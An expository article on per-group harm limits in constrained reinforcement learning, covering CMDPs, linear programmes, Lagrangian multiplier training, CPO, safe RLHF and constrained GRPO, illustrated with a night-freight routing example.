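# Per-group harm limits in constrained reinforcement learning

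## What a per-group harm limit is and how it is written down

A per-group harm limit is an upper bound on the expected harm that an automated decision system may do to one named group of people. Each group has its own bound, so low harm to one group cannot offset high harm to another. These limits are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward. That procedure takes no account of who bears the side effects. If the most rewarding course of action puts all the noise, delay or risk on one neighbourhood, the system learns to take it. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a video platform whose algorithm promotes white creators more than minority creators. The neglected creators may leave, making the platform's content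 more uniform and its users less satisfied.

Some researchers write harm limits into the training problem. Others prefer to penalise harm, optimise for whichever group does worst, or test the finished system and not deploy it if it fails. These proposals all use mathematical language from the theory of sequential decisions.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system observes a state, meaning everything the model records about the present situation, and chooses an action. The state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect those probabilities.

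A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system chooses. It may be random, in which case it gives each action a probability in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The usual yardstick for a policy is its expected return, the average over many runs of the total reward:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. A problem with a fixed number of steps does not need it. In reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are not known in advance, so the system must use trial runs, called episodes, to search for a policy with a high expected return.

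The simplest such problems, called bandit problems, have a single state. Suppose a city sends its night freight by one of three routes. Route A crosses the district where group 2 lives, route B crosses group 1's district, and route C is a slow ring road that passes no homes. The reward is the value of the freight delivered in a night. The harm to a group is the sleep its average member loses, in some agreed unit.

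| Action | Reward | Harm to group 1 | Harm to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If reward is the only objective, the best policy is to choose A every night. It earns 10, group 2 suffers a harm of 8 each time, and group 1 suffers none.

### Adding the limits

To limit harm, the designer first has to record it. A harm signal $h_g(s,a)$ is the number recorded at each step for the harm done to group $g$, and its expected total $J_g(\pi)$ has the same form as the expected return, with $h_g$ in place of $r$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) then asks for the policy that solves

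$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g(\pi) \le d_g \;\text{ for every group } g,$$

where $d_g$ is the limit for group $g$. A policy that meets every limit is feasible. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement, and they trace its popularity to the shared form of reward and harm: tools built to estimate the one also work for the other. Some texts state the constraints as floors under additional rewards. Harm is then a negative reward and the inequality changes direction, with no change in substance.

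If each group in the freight example has a limit of 2, the policy may use route A with probability at most 1/4, because A does a harm of 8 to group 2. The same arithmetic limits route B to 1/4 because of its harm to group 1. Moving probability from the ring road, C, to A or B raises the expected reward, so the best permitted policy uses A with probability 1/4, B with 1/4 and C with 1/2. Its expected reward is $2.5 + 2 + 2 = 6.5$ and its expected harms are (2, 2). Both limits are binding, meaning that the policy meets them exactly.

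A designer who cares about overall harm but not how it is distributed might set a single limit on the average harm across everyone. This pooled limit has the form $\sum_g w_g J_g(\pi) \le d$, where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. With two groups of equal size and a pooled limit of 2, routes A and B each cause an average harm of 4, so the policy can use them on at most half of the nights combined. Since A earns more than B, the policy uses A on all of those nights.

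| Rule | A | B | C | Reward | Harm to groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | (0, 8) |
| Pooled limit of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 7 | (0, 4) |
| Limit of 2 for each group | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 6.5 | (2, 2) |

The pooled limit halves the harm, but all the remaining harm falls on group 2, at twice the level its own limit would allow. Per-group limits of 2 guarantee a pooled average of at most 2, but a pooled limit of 2 does not guarantee that each group stays within 2. In this example, the per-group limits reduce reward by half a unit compared with the pooled limit.

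Equal group sizes flatter the pooled limit. If group 2 made up a tenth of the population, sending every lorry through its district would produce an average harm of only 0.8, well under 2, and the pooled limit would permit route A every night. In fact it would do so for any share up to a quarter. The smaller the group, the less a pooled limit protects it, whereas the bound $J_2(\pi) \le 2$ is the same whatever the group's size. (It protects only the groups that somebody has chosen to name, and that choice is a problem of its own.)

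The two harms are equal here because both limits are 2 and both bind. The CMDP does not require equal harms. That would take a parity constraint, which bounds the difference between groups' outcomes.

### From policies to a linear programme

With one state it was easy to find the best policy by hand. With thousands of states, today's action changes which situations arise tomorrow, and expected harm becomes a complicated function of the probabilities in the policy. The standard way out is to describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. This description is the policy's occupancy measure. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) defines it for long-running systems as the average share of time spent on each pair. In the discounted case,

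$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes all the values add up to 1.

The gain is that both reward and harm become plain weighted sums. Expected return is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and expected harm to group $g$ is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,h_g(s,a)$, each up to the factor $(1-\gamma)$. Not every set of numbers $x$ corresponds to a policy, because the system cannot spend time in a state without getting there. The numbers must be non-negative and must satisfy one balance equation for each state:

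$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;=\; \gamma \sum_{u,a} P(s \mid u,a)\, x(u,a) \;+\; (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)$$

The left side is the weight on state $s$. The right side adds the weight from moves into $s$, which follow action $a in state $u$ with probability $P(s \mid u,a)$, and from runs that begin in $s$, which have probability $\mu(s)$. These conditions and the harm limits are all linear in $x$, so the problem is a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear conditions, for which efficient methods have long existed. In the freight example, the problem is to maximise $10x_A + 8x_B + 4x_C$ subject to $8x_B \le 2$, $8x_A \le 2$, $x_A + x_B + x_C = 1$ and no negative values.

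Once a solver has found the best $x$, the policy follows by division. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of that state's total weight:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

In a state with no weight, the policy can choose any action. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses the same division to prove that policies don't need memory. Applying the division to the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that depends on the full history of the run, gives a policy that depends only on the current state. The new policy has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and the same expected harm to every group.

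The linear programme requires known transition probabilities and a list of states short enough to write down. Large learning systems have neither, so they usually approach the solution it defines by using multipliers, which are penalty weights adjusted during training.

### How much randomness the limits require

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but adding limits removes that guarantee. In the freight example, the only deterministic policy that meets the limits is to take the ring road every night. It earns 4, while a policy that randomises can earn 6.5.

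The amount of randomising stays small, though. Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs that with $K$ limits there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most $K$ states. If the linear programme has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of balance equations plus the number of limits. That allows one action per state and at most $K$ extra actions in all. The freight problem reaches this maximum, with three actions for one state and two limits. A system with a million states and limits for twenty groups needs to randomise in at most twenty states.

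The same bound holds in other versions of the problem. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run average reward, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the bound on extra actions to discounted problems with countably infinite states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows, for long-run averages, that a mixture of $r+1$ deterministic policies is enough, where $r$ is the number of independent binding limits, so limits with room to spare do not increase the number of policies needed.

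Szepesvári notes that letting chance decide what happens to people in identical situations raises questions of accountability and explanation, and that in many applications it is too hard to get people to accept. But banning randomisation can reduce the reward and makes the problem harder to compute. He shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems.

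A second difference from ordinary MDPs matters more for harm limits. The best policy under a limit depends on the mix of starting states, whereas without limits a single policy can be best for every mix. Szepesvári's example has a left and a right state, and a constrained score that must average at least zero. Only the first step counts. A system that starts on the left may stay, which changes neither reward nor score, or move right, which earns one unit of reward but lowers the score by one. A system that starts on the right gains one unit of each. If 60 per cent of runs start on the left, the best permitted policy moves right in two thirds of them. If 80 per cent start there, it may move right in only a quarter of them, so the policy that was best for the first mix now breaks the limit. A designer who verifies that $J_g(\pi) \le d_g$ has therefore done so for only one distribution of cases,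 and the same policy may break the limit if that distribution changes.

### Three meanings of a "hard" limit

No amount of extra reward can justify exceeding a limit in a CMDP, which is why people often call these limits hard. However, they bound an average over runs, which shows little about how harm clusters in time.

Three freight policies show the difference. The first draws a route at random every night, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for A, B and C. The second draws once, on the first night, with the same probabilities, and keeps that route. The third repeats a fixed four-night rota of A, B, C, C. If every night counts equally, all three earn 6.5 a night on average and do an expected harm of 2 a night to each group, so the linear programme does not distinguish between them. But under the second policy, group 2 has a one-in-four chance of suffering a harm of 8 every night forever.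 *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes optimal solutions to constrained problems in this form, as an initial random draw among deterministic policies, with one more policy than there are limits.

So it matters whether a limit on $H_g$, the total harm to group $g$ in one episode, holds in expectation, with high probability, or in every episode. The table applies each reading to the freight example, with one night as the episode and a 10 per cent tolerance for the probabilistic version.

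| The limit holds | Condition for each group | A, B, C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| in expectation | $\mathbb{E}[H_g] \le 2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 6.5 |
| with high probability | $\mathbb{P}(H_g > 2) \le 0.1$ | 1/10, 1/10, 4/5 | 5 |
| in every episode | $\mathbb{P}(H_g \le 2) = 1$ | 0, 0, 1 | 4 |

The standard CMDP limits only expected harm. Under its best policy, one group or the other suffers a harm of 8, four times its limit, on half of all nights. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost, so a claim that a system "satisfies its safety constraints" should usually be read as a claim about expected harm. Other work studies stricter limits. *Saute RL* (2022), for instance, defines a CMDP whose limit must hold almost surely, meaning with probability one. Wachi and colleagues conclude that such limits usually bring more safety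 and less reward, which matches the freight figures.

If harm is never negative, a limit $d_g$ on expected harm also limits the chance of a bad episode. The probability that harm reaches a level $a$ is at most $d_g/a$. With a limit of 2, the chance of a harm of 8 or more is at most one in four, and under the best permitted policy it is exactly one in four for each group.

Wachi and colleagues show that when harm is a count of incidents, the probability of at least one incident in an episode never exceeds the expected number of incidents. A limit of 0.1 expected incidents per episode therefore also guarantees at most a 10 per cent chance of any incident. It is stricter than a 10 per cent limit on that probability, because a policy that causes ten incidents in one episode out of twenty has only a 5 per cent chance of an incident but averages 0.5 incidents per episode. A limit of 2 expected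 incidents, however, allows an incident in every episode.

This dependence on the numbers explains why papers seem to conflict. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the cumulative limit as the more lenient form, and derives bounds showing that working with the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that, with a suitable signal, an expected limit implies a probabilistic one, but also that the two formulations are not equivalent. A designer who wants the probabilistic guarantee from an ordinary CMDP has to choose the harm signal and threshold so that the guarantee follows from them.

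*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the expected and every-episode readings on a toy problem. At each step the system can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. When total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. When only the expected damage must stay at or below $c$, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step, which is 5/6 for $c = 5$. The average damage is again 5, but about a third of episodes exceed 5, and roughly one in seven ends with more than 10.

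The every-episode policy in this experiment had to go left five times and then stop, which a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, cannot do. Castellano and colleagues prove that memoryless policies are in general not enough for limits of this kind, but that they suffice once the remaining damage budget is added to the state. The freight rota works on the same principle. Over four nights, with a total allowance of 8 for each group, it uses each district once and the ring road twice, never exceeds either allowance, and still earns 6.5 a night. The every-episode reading reduced reward by 2.5 units when applied to single nights, but does not reduce it when applied to four-night totals. How much a strict limit reduces reward therefore depends in part on the period over which the designer adds up the harm, though a longer period permits worse nights within it.

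## The case for stating each limit as a constraint

A designer can keep harm down more simply than with a CMDP by multiplying the harm by a fixed penalty weight, subtracting the result from the reward and training as usual. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They want the training problem to specify the required level instead. They write about deep learning in general, where the requirement might be a memory budget for a phone or a ban on unsafe answers from a chatbot, and they accept penalties for soft preferences.

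Part of the argument for constraints is that a limit is stated in units of harm. In the freight example, a limit of 2 means two units of lost sleep a night. Residents can argue that this is too much, and they can measure their sleep to check whether the limit is met. They can't check a penalty weight of 0.7 this way, because it is an exchange rate between freight and sleep, and the resulting harm depends on what else the policy could earn. If the city began to count freight in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, every weight would have to shrink a thousandfold to leave the policy unchanged, while the limits would stay at 2.

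Stating limits as constraints also makes designers easier to hold accountable. Raising a limit from 2 to 3 visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should show no gap between groups. Its designers accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. Anyone could still measure the gap, but there is no stated level to compare it with.

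A designer can train with penalties and still publish a limit, so accountability comes more from the published number than from the training method. Constrained training also steers the optimiser towards that number. Ramirez and colleagues also claim that on some problems no fixed penalty weight leads to the constrained solution, which is a separate dispute. They concede that constrained problems can be harder to solve and that a limit met on training data may be exceeded on new data, but they point out that penalties generalise no better.

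### What it costs to find a penalty weight

Ramirez and colleagues wanted to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the network kept 84.5 per cent of its connections active, and with a weight of 1 it kept 25.3 per cent. Five rounds of bisection between these weights, each a full training run, gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 per cent. It therefore took seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target, whereas they report that constrained training needs one.

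That single run comes from earlier work by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, and the paper's own seventh network is slightly over the cap. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs, so a designer who cared only about staying under the cap could have kept the network with 25.3 per cent and lost almost no accuracy. The search matters when overshooting sharply reduces the reward, as in the freight example, where avoiding all homes lowers it from 6.5 to 4.

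In their other experiment, a linear classifier had to sort 400 points, half in each class, while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier that training adjusts. No fixed weight brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it between 50 and 54 per cent, and the next one overshot to 75 per cent, with an accuracy of 74 per cent. Constrained training hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84 per cent, 10 points higher. With the other five, the multiplier changed too slowly or, at a step size of zero, not at all.

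The choice of grid partly explains why none of the fixed weights worked. All 15 successful runs ended with a multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86, but the grid had no weights between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search may well find a weight that works. Their result is better read as evidence that the step size needs less precise tuning than a fixed weight. Runs with step sizes from about 0.002 to 100 all reached the target, while the usable weights lie in a narrow range. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5 per cent to the computing time here and under 2 per cent in the digit experiment.

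Neither experiment involves reinforcement learning, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found the same sensitivity there. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high safety costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

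Per-group limits make the search for weights harder, because the designer has to choose the weights jointly. If the city penalises only the harm to group 2, the lorries move to group 1's district. With ten candidate weights per group, two groups give 100 combinations and six groups give a million. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues likewise conclude from experiments in simulated environments that hand-built rewards do not scale well as tasks become more complex. Multipliers cope better with many groups. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work that used them for fairness constraints on 100 subgroups.

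### How multipliers enforce the limits

Constrained training gives each group a multiplier $\lambda_g \ge 0$ and adjusts it along the way. Both halves of the procedure come from one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big(J_g(\pi) - d_g\big)$$

If a policy breaks group $g$'s limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda_g$ makes the Lagrangian as low as one likes. If the policy is feasible, no bracket is positive, and the Lagrangian's lowest value over all multipliers is $J_R(\pi)$. Finding the policy that maximizes this lowest value is therefore the same as solving the CMDP.

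For the policy step, hold the multipliers still. The terms $\lambda_g d_g$ do not depend on the policy, and expected totals add up, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected return for the adjusted reward

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \sum_g \lambda_g\, h_g(s,a).$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any standard algorithm will do. For the multiplier step, hold the policy still. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_g$ is $-(J_g(\pi) - d_g)$, and the multipliers have to lower the Lagrangian, so a step of size $\eta$ against the derivative gives

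$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_g + \eta\,(J_g(\pi) - d_g)\big).$$

Taking the maximum with zero keeps each multiplier from turning negative, which would reward harm. A multiplier responds only to its own group's harm, which the designer estimates from recent episodes.

The table shows the freight example with multipliers starting at zero, $\eta = 0.05$, and the best route chosen again each round. If the route breaks a group's limit of 2, that group's harm is 8, so its multiplier rises by $0.05 \times (8 - 2) = 0.3$. If a group suffers no harm, its multiplier falls by 0.1, but never below zero.

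| Round | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Adjusted reward of A, B, C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10, 8, 4 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.6, 8, 4 | B |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.4, 5.6, 4 | A |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6, 6.4, 4 | B |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.8, 4, 4 | A |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.4, 4.8, 4 | B |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.2, 2.4, 4 | A |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8, 3.2, 4 | C |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6, 4, 4 | C |

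If ties go to the ring road, rounds 6 to 9 repeat indefinitely. Over that cycle, the routes' shares average 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is the best permitted policy, although no single round uses it.

The multipliers circle around $\lambda_1 = 1/2$ and $\lambda_2 = 3/4$, the values at which all three routes have an adjusted reward of 4. At its best value, a multiplier is the reward lost per unit of tightening its limit. If the city tightens group 2's limit from 2 to 1, route A may run on only an eighth of nights, and the best reward drops from 6.5 to 5.75, a loss of 3/4. Tightening group 1's limit by 1 instead reduces the best reward to 6, a loss of 1/2. A limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. A designer who sets limits therefore learns from training how much reward is lost by protecting each group, instead of having to guess beforehand.

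### When the multipliers lead to the right answer

Let $D(\lambda)$ be the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies for fixed multipliers $\lambda$. It is never below $P^\star$, the best reward that the limits permit, because the Lagrangian of a feasible policy is at least $J_R(\pi)$. The multipliers are trained to minimise $D(\lambda)$, and the duality gap is that minimum minus $P^\star$. In the freight example, $D(1/2, 3/4) = 4 + 2 \times 1/2 + 2 \times 3/4 = 6.5$, which equals $P^\star$, so the gap is zero. In other optimisation problems the gap can be positive, and the multipliers may then lead to the wrong solution.

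Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for discounted CMDPs under three assumptions. Rewards and harm signals must be bounded, the designer must be free to use any policy, and the Slater condition must hold, which means that at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit for every group, $J_g(\pi) < d_g$.

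The proof uses the occupancy measure. The result is not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of a policy's probabilities. However, any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policy under strict limits and the best policy under loose limits gives a policy that meets the average of the limits and earns the average of the rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and together with the Slater condition this implies that the duality gap is zero.

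The ring road satisfies the Slater condition for the freight limits, since it does no harm and the limits are 2. The condition also keeps the multipliers from running away. If some policy earns $R_0$ and leaves room of at least $m$ under every limit, its Lagrangian is at least $R_0 + m\sum_g \lambda_g$. At the best multipliers no policy's Lagrangian exceeds $P^\star$, so they sum to at most $(P^\star - R_0)/m$. Here that is $(6.5 - 4)/2 = 1.25$, exactly the sum of 1/2 and 3/4. A limit of zero on a harm that is never negative always fails the condition, because nothing can do less than no harm. (In a problem with finitely many states and actions the gap is still zero, by the theory of linear programmes.)

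The assumption about policies is harder to satisfy. A neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in every state, the multiplier method falls short of $P^\star$ by at most

$$\Big(B_0 + B \sum_g \lambda_g\Big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the harm signals, and the multipliers are the best ones for slightly tighter limits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last factor is $100\varepsilon$, and costly limits, which have high multipliers, widen the gap further. The authors concede that most networks in use do not meet this standard, because they output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles cannot split its journeys between a left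 and a right turn without often steering between them.

Their convergence result also assumes that each policy step comes close to the best policy for the current multipliers. They tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge that the system had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each policy step exactly, but shrank more slowly when they took one gradient step instead, and a system that lumped too many grid squares together could not learn a successful policy.

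*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than a conventional one, apart from the search for the multipliers. This supports using constraints, but Paternain and colleagues also observe that fixed weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs. When policies are unrestricted, the claim that weights cannot reach the constrained solution is therefore much weaker. In reinforcement learning, the case for constraints rests more on tuning and accountability.

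### Keeping harm near the limit during training

Multiplier training aims at a feasible policy in the end and allows violations along the way. That is a poor arrangement if the system learns while it operates on real people. Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to control harm at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the new policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted reward subject to

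$$J_g(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_g(s,a)\big] \le d_g \;\text{ for every } g, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $A_g(s,a)$ is the extra harm to group $g$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$. The average uses states from the current policy and actions from the new one, so the first condition predicts the new policy's harm from data already collected. The second limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, because the prediction is reliable only when the policies are close. CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at each update. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces harm.

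Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update the harm is at most

$$d_g + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_g}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_g$ is the largest average extra harm in any one state. The guarantee can be weak. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the added term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_g$, whereas a harm signal between 0 and 1 can never add up to more than 100.

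CPO did much better in simulation than the bound requires, holding the cost close to the limit while primal-dual training overshot and undershot it. Under primal-dual training, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its cost rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward. Each experiment had only one limit, so they don't show how CPO handles many groups at once. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same update.

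Other researchers kept the multipliers and changed how they move. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late and, once the multiplier is high, lets go late. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, long used in thermostats and industrial machinery, adds a term for the present violation and another for its rate of change. With $e_k = J_g(\pi_k) - d_g$, a basic version is

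$$\lambda_g = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel brought this to reinforcement learning in 2020. Ramirez and colleagues tested a version without the derivative term on a small problem where the plain update never settled on the solution, and their version found the right answer at every limit they tried. It adds settings to tune, which weakens the claim that constraints save tuning. For large networks, Ramirez and colleagues still recommend trying plain multipliers first and adding this kind of damping if training oscillates.

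### Limits in the training of language models

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a safety limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) describes how it works. A separate cost model learns from judgements of which answer is less safe and from labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, so that positive scores indicate unsafe answers. Primal-dual training then maximises reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, while keeping the expected cost below a threshold.

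Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so most work in the area limits the average cost instead. The difference is large in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a model to an average cost of −0.58, just inside a limit of zero, but individual scores varied by about 16.7 either side, so a good share of answers almost certainly still counted as unsafe.

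In the same test, Beaver-v1, a model trained with Safe RLHF, had an average cost of −11.64, far below the limit, but its reward was only 0.39, compared with 4.26 for Liu and colleagues' model. The two started from different base models, so the training methods may not account for the whole difference. Both methods use a single pooled limit, averaged over all prompts. Safe RLHF uses three models, one each for reward, cost and language. With a separate cost model for each of twenty groups, it would need twenty-two.

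Constrained GRPO extends the idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train language models. "Group" here means a batch of answers that the model samples for the same prompt, not a group of people. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the batch's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. With several signals to combine, the designer can apply the multipliers before or after this normalisation, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order matters.

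Suppose the designer first computes $S = R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$ from the reward $R$ and the costs $C_k$, and then normalises. Written in terms of the separately normalised signals $Z_R$ and $Z_k$, the result is

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S} Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S} Z_k,$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the batch. The effective multiplier is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, and $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers at once.

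A batch of four freight nights, on routes A, B, C and C, shows the effect. If $\lambda_1$ stays at 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the combined scores change from (5.2, 4, 4, 4) to (4.4, 4, 4, 4), and their standard deviation falls to a third of its previous value. Group 1's effective multiplier therefore rises from 3.3 to 10, even though $\lambda_1$ has not changed. The reward's weight grows in the same proportion within one batch, but across batches with different spreads, the balance between reward and harm shifts in ways the designer did not choose.

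Girgis and colleagues normalise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers, so each effective multiplier is $\lambda_k$. They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. It also changes what a multiplier means, because harm and reward are now measured in standard deviations. In the freight batch, the multipliers that make the three routes equal become 2/3 and 1 instead of 1/2 and 3/4, and they no longer directly give the reward lost per unit of harm.

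Their largest test was on simulated driving. Following Roy and colleagues, they recorded each violation as 0 or 1, so each limit was a permitted rate, here 1 per cent for each of three kinds of violation. The first three columns give the share of ordinary test scenes without a violation, against a target of 0.99. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict scores.

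| Training method | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score | Overall score, harder scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights, applied after | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, multipliers applied before | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, multipliers applied after | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
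| PPO, multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Multipliers beat the fixed weights, though Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, and a longer search might have closed some of the gap. The multipliers worked better when applied after normalisation than before. PPO had fewer collisions and the best overall score in the harder scenes. But only one of the nine violation rates under multipliers met its limit. The method that left the drivable area least often still did so in 7 per cent of scenes, seven times the permitted rate.

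A second test, on school mathematics problems, rewarded short answers and set limits on errors and malformed output. At the largest of three model sizes, applying the multipliers after normalisation gave 88.7 per cent correct answers, compared with 73.1 per cent for applying them before normalisation and 89.1 per cent for PPO. At the two smaller sizes, applying them after normalisation beat PPO by 11 and 16 percentage points.

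## The case for putting a price on harm instead

The theoretical argument for penalising harm in the reward, instead of limiting it, starts from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, avoiding harm to people is one of those purposes, and the reward can express it without separate limits.

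### When a single reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

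- Completeness: the designer can rank any two lotteries, possibly as equal.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y exactly when a chance $p$ of X, and otherwise Z, is at least as good as the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

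The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is their own. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility $u$ that satisfies

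$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. Each step then contributes a reward $r(t)$ that doesn't depend on the rest of the history. A designer who accepts the five conditions and cares about both freight and sleep therefore already has an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone has written it down.

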